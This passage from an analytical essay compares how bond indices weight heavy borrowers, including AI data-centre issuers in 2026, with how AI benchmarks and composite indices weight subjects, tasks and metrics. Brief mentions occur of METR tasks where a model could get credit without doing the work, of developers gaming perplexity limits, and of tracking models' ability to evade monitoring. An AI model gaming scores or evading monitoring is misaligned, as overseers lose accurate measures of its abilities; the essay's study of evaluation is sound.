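Morningstar looked at what happened to the 45 companies that appeared among the ten largest holdings of LQD between 2002 and 2017. LQD is an exchange-traded fund that holds US investment-grade corporate bonds. Two of the companies, Sprint and Telecom Italia, later fell below investment grade, but Morningstar points out that investors who held their bonds to maturity lost no money. Six others were taken over, and their bondholders got everything they were owed.

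Two out of 45 is a low rate, but Morningstar gives no rate for the fund's smaller holdings, so the figure can't show whether large borrowers did better or worse than small ones. The reassurance about holding to maturity also doesn't apply to an investment-grade index fund, which has to sell bonds once a downgrade removes them from its index.

The two companies in Morningstar's count don't include General Motors, which was among the largest corporate borrowers in the world when it lost its investment-grade rating. On 5 May 2005, S&P cut GM from BBB- to BB and Ford from BBB- to BB+. GM may never have ranked among LQD's ten largest holdings, or Morningstar's count may have missed it. Either way, the ten largest holdings of a single fund are a poor sample of the biggest debtors.

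GM's decline followed the pattern of firm A in the worked example. Its bonds had already lost much of their value before the downgrade, so investment-grade funds sold at low prices. GM then entered the high-yield indices as one of their largest borrowers, and in June 2009 it filed for bankruptcy. High-yield indices take in large companies that have lost their investment-grade ratings, which may be one reason why weighting by debt cost investors more there than among investment-grade bonds. GM's bankruptcy also happened during the period that Arnott and colleagues studied, and it was large enough that it could account for a good part of their high-yield result.

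However, the headline debt exaggerated GM's own burden. GM and its lending arm, GMAC, together owed close to $300 billion in 2005, most of it GMAC's. GMAC had lent the money to car buyers and others, who were paying it back. It survived the financial crisis with government help, while its former parent went bankrupt. An index that added up the whole group's debts would have treated a finance company and a struggling manufacturer as one very large bad borrower.

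Among governments, Argentina best supports Siegel's argument. It made up 23% of an emerging-market index and defaulted in 2001. The evidence from the euro-area debt crisis is more mixed. At the end of 2007, government debt was about 65% of GDP in the euro area as a whole. It was a little over 100% in Greece and Italy, about 87% in Belgium, 36% in Spain and 24% in Ireland. Greece effectively defaulted in March 2012, when private bondholders gave up 53.5% of the face value of their bonds. Italy and Belgium paid in full. Ireland needed rescue loans in 2010, and Spain borrowed from its European partners in 2012 to recapitalize its banks.

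Government debt relative to GDP was a warning sign for Greece but not for Ireland or Spain, where the dangerous borrowing was private until governments had to support their banks. An investor who had switched from debt weights to GDP weights in 2007 would have held about 0.6 times as much Greek debt, but 1.8 times as much Spanish debt and 2.7 times as much Irish debt. Greece was also a small part of the market. The WGBI dropped it in mid-2010, after both S&P and Moody's had rated it junk, so funds tracking that index sold at depressed prices well before the restructuring.

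### What the remedies cost

Index providers can loosen the link between debt and weight by capping each borrower's weight, giving every borrower the same weight, or weighting by assets, sales, GDP or a measure of ability to repay. All of these methods spread the risk differently, but they also make a fund trade more and hold more of the bonds that are hardest to buy.

The table shows how four funds in the three-firm example fare when A's bonds fall to 70, after A has borrowed its extra $40 billion. The cap is 40% because, with only three firms, at least one must make up a third or more of any fund.

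| Weighting | Loss when A's bonds fall | Purchase of A's bonds needed afterwards, as a share of the fund | Total money that can follow the scheme before it needs all of C's bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 21.4% | None | The whole market |
| Market value, capped at 40% | 12.0% | 8.2% | $50 billion |
| Equal weights | 10.0% | 7.4% | $30 billion |
| Assets | 8.6% | 6.7% | $28 billion |

Each alternative cuts the loss by roughly half or more, but each also requires the fund to buy more of A's bonds after the fall, because A's share of the fund has dropped below its target. Such purchases were profitable in emerging markets between 1997 and 2009, when many distressed bonds recovered. They would be a bad trade if A, whose debts now exceed its assets, defaulted. Morningstar counts low turnover and a tilt towards easily traded bonds among the main advantages of market-value weighting.

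The last column quantifies Frankel's objection to GDP weights. Investors following an asset-weighted strategy would own all $10 billion of C's bonds once they had invested $28 billion in the $140 billion market. Equal weights have the same problem, which is worse in an index with hundreds of small issuers whose bonds rarely trade.

*Designing a corporate bond index on solvency criteria* (Lauren Stagnol, 2015) proposes weighting corporate bonds by the issuer's ability to repay. When A borrows 40 billion to cover its losses, its debt rises from 75% to 125% of its assets, and this index would cut its weight. The fund sells near face value and avoids most of the loss if A publishes its accounts before investors notice the problem, but sells at 70 if they notice first. The method therefore works only when accounts contain news that prices don't yet reflect, and bond prices often move before the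 accounts come out.

Caps are the most common remedy and the easiest to explain, but they need plenty of borrowers. A 2% cap requires at least 50. The WGBI has 27 countries, so its lowest possible cap is 3.7%, which would weight them all equally. On Marshall's figures for January 2026, a fund tracking that index that switched from debt weights to GDP weights would have to put another 22.7% of its money into Chinese government bonds. The switch would reduce its exposure to heavily indebted countries but leave a third of its money in China.

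Writers for investors disagree about how widely bond funds use caps. Mellon's *Global Macro Views* describes issuer caps and sector limits as normal features of passive bond funds. Mark Versey, chief executive of the fund manager Aviva Investors, writes of passive funds with no built-in caps and wants investors to choose capped or actively managed ones. His article is marketing for a firm that manages bonds actively (Versey, 2026). Both descriptions fit some funds, because many indices come in a standard version and a capped one.

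### The heaviest corporate borrowers in 2026

The companies building data centres for AI have become some of the largest borrowers in the bond market within two years. The five biggest American ones are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which investors call hyperscalers because they run very large computing networks. Together they issued about $35 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024, according to *Economics and markets*, a commentary for the fund company Vanguard (Baynes, 2026). They issued $93 billion in 2025 and about $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026.

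By late November, Amazon had borrowed $63 billion in dollars and the equivalent of about $36 billion in other currencies during the year, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Alphabet had borrowed $45 billion in dollars and the equivalent of $35 billion in other currencies. Meta and Oracle had borrowed $25 billion each, and Microsoft had issued no bonds.

Single companies still have small weights. In August 2026 Amazon ranked fifth in the Bloomberg US Corporate Index, with 1.4% of its $7.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds, and Oracle ranked eighth, with 1.3%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes*. Both weights are below the 1.93% that the largest company had in Lehman's broad index in 2003, and a 2% cap would not affect either company.

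The five hyperscalers' share of the index rose from 2.67% at the end of 2024 to 4.85%, according to figures from the consultancy bfinance in Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors*. If spending on AI disappoints, all five may suffer, and limiting each company's weight separately does not address that shared risk.

Many of the five companies' bonds are not due for decades, which makes their prices more sensitive to interest rates. Hedgeweek reports that their average duration, a measure of that sensitivity in years, is 8.4, compared with 6.4 for the whole index. The companies therefore account for 6.3% of the index's interest-rate risk, although they make up 4.85% of its value.

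Wider definitions give larger shares. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* estimates that technology as a whole makes up about 10% of the Bloomberg index and banks about 21%. Quartz (2026) reports that all debt tied to AI had reached 14% of the high-grade market by October 2025 and had overtaken American banks in a JPMorgan index. The numbers are much lower in Europe, where *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, puts the hyperscalers at slightly over 1% of the main euro corporate bond indices.

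The technology sector grew in the Bloomberg index almost entirely because its companies issued more bonds. Between the end of 2024 and August 2026, the amount the sector owed rose by 27.5% and the market value of its bonds rose by 27.8%, according to Chief Investment Officer. Rising prices therefore contributed almost nothing. The sector's weight increased because the index as a whole grew by only 10.3%.

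Most of these borrowers are creditworthy, however. Duquerroy and colleagues place Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in the AA and AAA rating classes, while most euro-area companies are rated A or BBB. The concentration is greatest among the safest bonds. Hedgeweek reports a MetLife Investment Management estimate that AI-linked companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, make up 34.6% of Bloomberg's index of AA corporate bonds, up from 0.6% in 2020. An investor who buys that index to avoid weak companies therefore puts about a third of the money into AI-linked companies.

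Earnings have also grown nearly as much as debt. Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at Invesco, which may own this debt, calculates that the hyperscalers' debts have risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly earnings, far below the multiples of 2.5 to 3.0 that Morningstar reported for American companies in general. Brill expects the group's free cash flow (what is left after investment) to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 before it recovers.

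Oracle is the exception and the closest thing to a "bum" among the heavy issuers. S&P cut it to BBB-, one step above junk, on 9 July 2026. Oracle had spent almost $24 billion more than it took in during the year to the end of May, and S&P thought the gap could widen to $42 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. About half of Oracle's contracted revenue depended on a single customer. Koharki (2026) argues in an opinion article, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, that even BBB- was too generous. Moody's confirmed a rating one step higher, Baa2, on 2 November, with a negative outlook, and gave the same rating to a planned $10 billion issue, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

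A downgrade of Oracle to junk would test Siegel's argument on a large scale. Bfinance estimates that about $94 billion of Oracle's bonds would leave the investment-grade indices, which matches the 1.3% weight fairly well. Stanciuc puts Oracle's outstanding debt at $117 billion, so some of it may not qualify for the indices. A downgrade by S&P alone would not remove the bonds, because Bloomberg uses the middle rating from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and two of the three agencies would have to rate Oracle as junk. Oracle would then almost certainly become the largest borrower in the US high-yield market, much as GM did after 2005.

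Versey fears that index funds are making the problem worse, because their automatic buying keeps interest costs low enough for heavy borrowers to borrow again. Versey compares this with the American shale boom of the 2010s, when energy companies borrowed heavily at low rates and investors later took severe losses. The article gives no figures for how much of the demand for that debt came from index funds.

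Bond prices in 2026 have reflected the extra debt. Duquerroy and colleagues found that investors were asking hyperscalers for a higher premium on their euro bonds, and that the premium rose on news of more spending or borrowing, while other issuers' premiums stayed roughly stable. Oracle's ten-year bonds already had yields closer to those of junk bonds when S&P downgraded the company. The average premium on US investment-grade bonds was still small, at less than 0.8 percentage points according to Brill.

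Some of the debt is also outside the indices. In October 2025, Meta and funds affiliated with the private capital firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture for a data centre, and a separate company sold $27 billion of bonds to pay for it. Meta guaranteed up to $28 billion of the data centre's value, but the OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* (2026) explains that neither the bonds nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet. Meta's index weight therefore understates what it could have to pay. The same chapter projects that nine large technology companies will invest $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If bonds fund half of that, the companies' borrowing in 2030 would equal 15% of recent annual bond issuance by non-financial companies worldwide.

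### How the three claims fare

Government debt is concentrated, with three countries making up most of the WGBI. American corporate debt is only slightly concentrated if each company counts separately, but more seriously so if companies that depend on the same AI spending count as one.

The evidence that heavy borrowers are worse comes mainly from high-yield bonds, and most of that evidence is one 13-year sample from a firm with a product to sell. In investment-grade bonds, the cost of weighting by debt was too small to distinguish from zero. Among governments, the result depended on the crisis, since Argentina fits the claim but Ireland and Spain do not. Lenders to emerging-market governments as a group did better with debt weights than with economic weights. In 2026, the heavy issuers include both Microsoft, rated AAA, and Oracle, rated BBB-.

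The records most clearly support the claim that a borrower can raise its own weight in the index. The hyperscalers nearly doubled their share in under two years by issuing bonds.

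## What an inspection of AI benchmarks shows about their weights

Bond index providers publish their weights, but AI benchmarks often have no written weights, so a reader has to work them out from the number of questions or the scoring formula.

### Benchmarks that pool their questions

For several years, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was the standard test of what language models know. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020, with 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects. Their scoring program reports the share of all questions a model answers correctly, so each subject counts in proportion to its number of questions.

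| Subject | Questions | Share of the pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 5.6% |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 4.4% |
| High school psychology | 545 | 3.9% |
| Each of the ten smallest subjects | 100 | 0.7% |

With equal-category weighting, each subject would have a weight of 1.75%. The effective number of subjects is 29.9, so MMLU is about as concentrated as a test of 30 equally weighted subjects. Law counts 15 times as much as abstract algebra, mainly because the students who collected the questions from free online material, such as practice papers for professional exams, found far more for law.

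MMLU no longer separates the best models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, is much more concentrated. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The tasks come from 12 projects, but 231 tasks (46.2%) are from the web framework Django. The algebra package SymPy is next with 75, and the smallest project, Flask, has one. The effective number of projects is 3.9, lower than the 4.8 for the WGBI, and Django's share is larger than the United States' share of the bond index.

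### Whether the heavy subjects and projects have more faults

In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues published *Are We Done with MMLU?*, which introduced a corrected sample called MMLU-Redux. They rechecked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects for wrong answers in the key, multiple correct answers and unclear wording. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, which is why Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%.

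The subjects with the highest fault rates are small. Gema and colleagues found faults in 57% of the virology questions they checked, 26% in logical fallacies and 25% in college chemistry. Together these subjects have 429 questions, which make up 3.1% of the pooled score but would make up 5.3% if every subject had equal weight. By the covariance identity, their small size makes the pooled fault rate about 0.6 points lower than the average across subjects.

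Professional law could cancel that advantage by itself, because it was worse than average and has 9.2 points more weight than it would if subjects were weighted equally. A fault rate of 13% in law would bring the gap to zero, and a rate of 20% would make the pooled score about 0.6 points worse than the equal-subject one. A sample of 100 questions measures a 13% rate only to within about 7 points, so MMLU-Redux can't show which score is worse. It gives no good evidence that larger subjects are worse, and any effect is probably small.

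The best evidence on SWE-bench Verified is how OpenAI made it from the original SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023. OpenAI had 93 software developers review a random sample of 1,699 tasks, and discarded about two-thirds of them because their descriptions were vague or their tests would reject a correct solution. If Django's tasks had been worse than the others, Django's share of the tasks would have fallen.

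| Project | Tasks in SWE-bench | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 850 | 231 | 27% |
| SymPy | 386 | 75 | 19% |
| scikit-learn | 229 | 32 | 14% |
| Sphinx | 187 | 44 | 24% |
| Matplotlib | 184 | 34 | 18% |
| Other seven projects | 458 | 84 | 18% |

The review made the benchmark cleaner and more concentrated. Django's share rose from 37% to 46% because its tasks passed review more often than those of any other large project. By the reviewers' standards, the project with the most weight was also the soundest, which is the opposite of a bums problem.

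The reviewers missed many faults, however. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the benchmark. Because OpenAI chose the tasks this way, its audit can't show whether Django has more than its share of the faults, but neither check suggests that they cluster there.

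### The Artificial Analysis index

Some composite scores have weights their makers chose. The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in four categories, and each category is worth 25%. The first four columns of the table come from the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes version 5.0.1. The last two are calculated from those four.

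| Evaluation | Category | Items | Nominal weight | Weight by item count | Weight of one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 91 | 15% | 1.8% | 0.165% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 5% | 12.7% | 0.008% |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.050% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 132 | 15% | 2.6% | 0.114% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 66 | 10% | 1.3% | 0.152% |
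| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 70 | 15% | 1.4% | 0.214% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Science | 40 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.250% |
| AA-Omniscience | General | 3,000 | 15% | 58.2% | 0.005% |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 10% | 19.4% | 0.010% |

If Artificial Analysis pooled all 5,156 items, AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, would make up most of the index, and the effective number of evaluations would be 2.5. With the weights Artificial Analysis chose, the effective number is 8.0, close to the maximum of nine.

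They also make each item in a small evaluation count for a lot. One problem in CritPt, a test of research-level physics, counts as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions. If the marking key for one CritPt problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly loses a quarter of a point on the whole index. When the budget for checking items is limited, it therefore makes sense to start with the smallest evaluations, whereas in a pooled benchmark every item matters equally.

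Small evaluations are also less precise. If a model solves 30% of the problems in a 40-problem evaluation, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 7 points, or 0.7 points on the index after applying the 10% weight. HLE-Diamond has the same weight but 1,000 questions, so at the same success rate its error would be only 0.14 points on the index. Artificial Analysis runs each CritPt problem five times, which reduces the random variation between attempts but not the error from having few problems.

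The category labels understate how much of the index involves programming. The coding category has 25% of the weight, but Terminal-Bench-Science, like Terminal-Bench, also requires models to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. These two evaluations and FrontierCode make up 40% of the index. If models that do well on one of the three tend to do well on the others, the evaluations form the kind of cluster that Rozeboom warned about.

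The scale used for AA-Briefcase scores changes the evaluation's effective weight, even though its nominal weight stays at 15%. Models work on long business projects, and judges compare their work in pairs. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to a model's lead on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would add 1.5 points, doubling AA-Briefcase's influence on comparisons between models whose scores stay between 0 and 1.

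Scoring rules also set weights within an item. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, with 1,275 marking criteria in total, or about 13 per task. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. If a model had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass only about half of the tasks.

Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, recalculates the category scores from the published results. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Its total of 26.0 is the plain average of these four scores. Raschka warns against comparing totals from different versions of the index, because a difference may come from changes in the evaluations rather than in the models.

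### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its *Epoch Capabilities Index* without assigning a weight to any of them. The index places models on a single scale using item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Anson Ho and colleagues adapted the theory to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Their formula gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a discrimination $\alpha_b$. It predicts the model's score as

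$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The predicted score is 50% when a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It rises towards 100% for stronger models and falls towards zero for weaker ones. Discrimination is the steepness of the rise, so on a benchmark with high discrimination, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score.

Epoch AI starts with a table of models' benchmark scores, which has many gaps because nobody tests every model on every benchmark. A computer then adjusts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model tested on only some benchmarks still gets an ability estimate, because the difficulties link the benchmarks together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, notes that Anthropic uses a version that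 adds its internal benchmarks.

The formula doesn't fix a zero point or a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, Epoch AI estimated that the leading models were improving by about 0.6 units a year. A year of improvement at that rate would raise a score from 50% to 65% on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1.

Although nobody writes down a weight, some benchmarks affect a model's result more than others. If the difficulties and discriminations stay fixed and the formula fits well, a small change in one benchmark score moves the estimated ability in proportion to the slope of that benchmark's curve:

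$$\text{influence of } b \text{ on } m \;\propto\; \alpha_b\, p_{mb}\,(1-p_{mb})$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%. The table shows each benchmark's share of influence for two invented models on three benchmarks that all have a discrimination of 1.

| Benchmark | Weaker model's score | Share of influence | Stronger model's score | Share of influence |
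|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 11.3% | 99% | 1.8% |
| Medium | 50% | 62.5% | 88% | 29.0% |
| Hard | 12% | 26.2% | 50% | 69.1% |

The weights therefore differ between models. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved has little effect on their ranking, but it still helps place weaker models. If the medium benchmark had a discrimination of 2, its share for the weaker model would rise from 62.5% to 77%.

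A low discrimination reduces a benchmark's influence, somewhat as a low price reduces a bond's weight in an index. A benchmark with many wrong answers in its marking key will usually agree poorly with the others, so the fit gives it a low discrimination even before anybody has found the errors. But the fit can't distinguish a faulty benchmark from a sound one that measures something unusual. Suppose Epoch AI used eight coding benchmarks and one on law. The fitted abilities would mostly reflect coding, and the law benchmark would probably get a low discrimination for disagreeing with them. A benchmark's influence therefore depends partly on how many similar benchmarks are included, while the number of items it contains has no direct effect.

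### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. To stop large families from dominating, METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 25 has a total weight of $25/\sqrt{25} = 5$. The table applies three weighting rules to a suite with families of 1, 4 and 25 tasks.

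| Tasks in the family | Item-count weighting | METR's rule | Equal weight for each family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 25 | 83.3% | 62.5% | 33.3% |

The square root is a compromise, and how well it works depends on how strongly results within a family are correlated. If the results of any two tasks in a family of $n$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the family contains as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent tasks. That is $n$ if the tasks are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. It equals $\sqrt{n}$ when $\rho = 1/(\sqrt{n}+1)$, which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.17 for a family of 25. METR's rule therefore suits a suite in which tasks in large families are less correlated than tasks in small ones. It would still give too much weight to a family of 25 near copies.

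In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* confirms that the new version keeps the original method, and its charts still mark each task's weight. METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could get credit without doing the work. The announcement doesn't report whether these tasks came from the larger families.

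A task's influence depends on its length as well as the size of its family, because the curve depends heavily on tasks close to the length where a model starts to fail. For the best models these are long tasks, and the suite has few of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the most relevant range, so one or two more successes could raise a model's time horizon significantly. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had been timed completing only five of the 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

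The results remain imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models solve more of the suite. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to the curve-fitting method that cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

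### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it requires no test questions at all. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage they call pretraining. To measure perplexity, they take text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average

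$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

is the log-perplexity, or loss, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$. Perplexity itself is $e^L$. A lower value means better prediction.

Every token has the same nominal weight, so long documents dominate the average. Suppose a test collection has one file of 9,000 tokens with a loss of 0.5 and ten files of 100 tokens with a loss of 1.5. The average loss is 0.6 over tokens but 1.41 over files. Effective weights differ from nominal ones because some tokens hardly distinguish one model from another. For example, every good model can predict a closing bracket in a computer program. If only 1% of tokens required careful reasoning, reducing the loss on them by 1 would lower the average by only 0.01.

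On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that AI developers could share (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

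OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed collection of text, all of it code from the company's own software. OpenAI concedes that the collection is small, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

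The choice of text may matter less than it seems. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of training data, using models that anyone can download. This fits the older finding that reweighting changes little when the parts are strongly correlated.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which is a more basic difficulty. Suppose two models predict the same paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company's system splits the paragraph into 130 tokens and another's splits it into 170, the average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would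 remove most of the problem.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important one for weights is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so perplexity in effect gives that stage a weight of zero.

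*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article that show how much this can hide. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also have almost equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz, who likes the proposal, similarly observes that in OpenAI's data, pretraining loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

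Ivanov's estimate suggests that this isn't limited to a few models. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to them, especially if they put all their effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

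Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the number by training a model or formatting the test differently. A company under a limit would want its models to look worse at prediction than they are. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be simple but considers most other measures even easier to game.

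The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic wants to track several things instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. If developers set a separate limit for each, they would not need to decide how much weight to give each one.

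## What happens to model rankings when the weights are changed

Most people who look at a composite score want to know which model is best, so the weights matter to them only if different weights would change the order of the models. Several groups of researchers have tested whether this happens by recalculating rankings from existing results.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the models' positions in two rankings. With $n$ models and no ties, it equals

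$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of places a model moves. Kendall's $\tau$ uses pairs of models. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both statistics are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Thirteen models form 78 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, 77 pairs keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 76/78, or 0.974. Swapping the two best models lowers $\tau$ by the same amount as swapping the two worst, and the same is true of Spearman's correlation. Either measure can therefore be close to 1 even when the top model has changed.

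### Rankings that hardly change

The most direct comparison of item-count and equal-category weighting is *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026), which gave 100 tasks in 13 categories to 40 models trained on DNA sequences. The two largest categories have 30 and 22 tasks, and the two smallest have one each. The two largest make up 52% of the score with item-count weighting and 15% when every category counts equally. Item-count weighting also reduces the effective number of categories from 13 to 6.0.

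The two rankings nevertheless have a Spearman correlation of 0.988, so a typical model moves about two places. The top five models are the same, but two of them swap positions. For unrelated and equally variable categories, Rozeboom's formula gives a correlation of only about 0.68 between the two scores. Models that do well in one category must therefore usually do well in the others, as Wilks's theorem requires.

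The weights mattered most for unusual models. Evo-1-131K, which was trained only on bacteria and similar organisms, lost the most from equal-category weighting, though it came last anyway. Twelve of the 13 categories cover organisms with more complex cells, so no set of weights could show how good Evo is with bacterial DNA. The 0.988 figure compares only two sets of weights. A laboratory that cared only about how proteins bind to DNA would choose Enformer, which leads that category by a wide margin but is not among the top five overall.

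*FinTrace* (Cao, Li et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that required looking up data with software tools. The overall score is the plain average of nine metrics. Formulas produce three of them, such as whether the model chose the right tools, and another AI model judges the other six, such as whether the final answer is correct. Cao and colleagues recalculated the ranking with each metric dropped in turn, with the two groups of metrics weighted equally, and with the median instead of the average. Kendall's $\tau$ between the original and new rankings never fell below 0.974, so at most one pair of models swapped places. The top three were always Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These tests didn't change the weights of the questions, so they don't show whether large groups of questions dominate the score.

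Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to move from first place because it beat GPT-5.4 on seven of the nine metrics. However, GPT-5.4 did better on correct final answers, which many users would consider the most important metric. Based on the published scores, GPT-5.4 would take the lead if correctness had more than about 48% of the weight, instead of 11%, and the other metrics shared the rest equally. Changing the judge had a slightly larger effect than any of the reweightings. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, two pairs of models swapped places, including those ranked second and third.

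*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of severity weighting. Investment bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each of 100 tasks, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company, and gave each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 points according to its importance. GPT-5.4 ranked first of nine models and stayed first under every other weighting that Lau and colleagues tried.

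The scores depend on the scoring rule much more than the rankings do. GPT-5.4 met slightly more than half of the weighted criteria, but only 2% of its work met all the 10-point criteria. By that stricter standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0% and the other seven models tied at 1%. GPT-5.4 still ranks first, but by only about one task.

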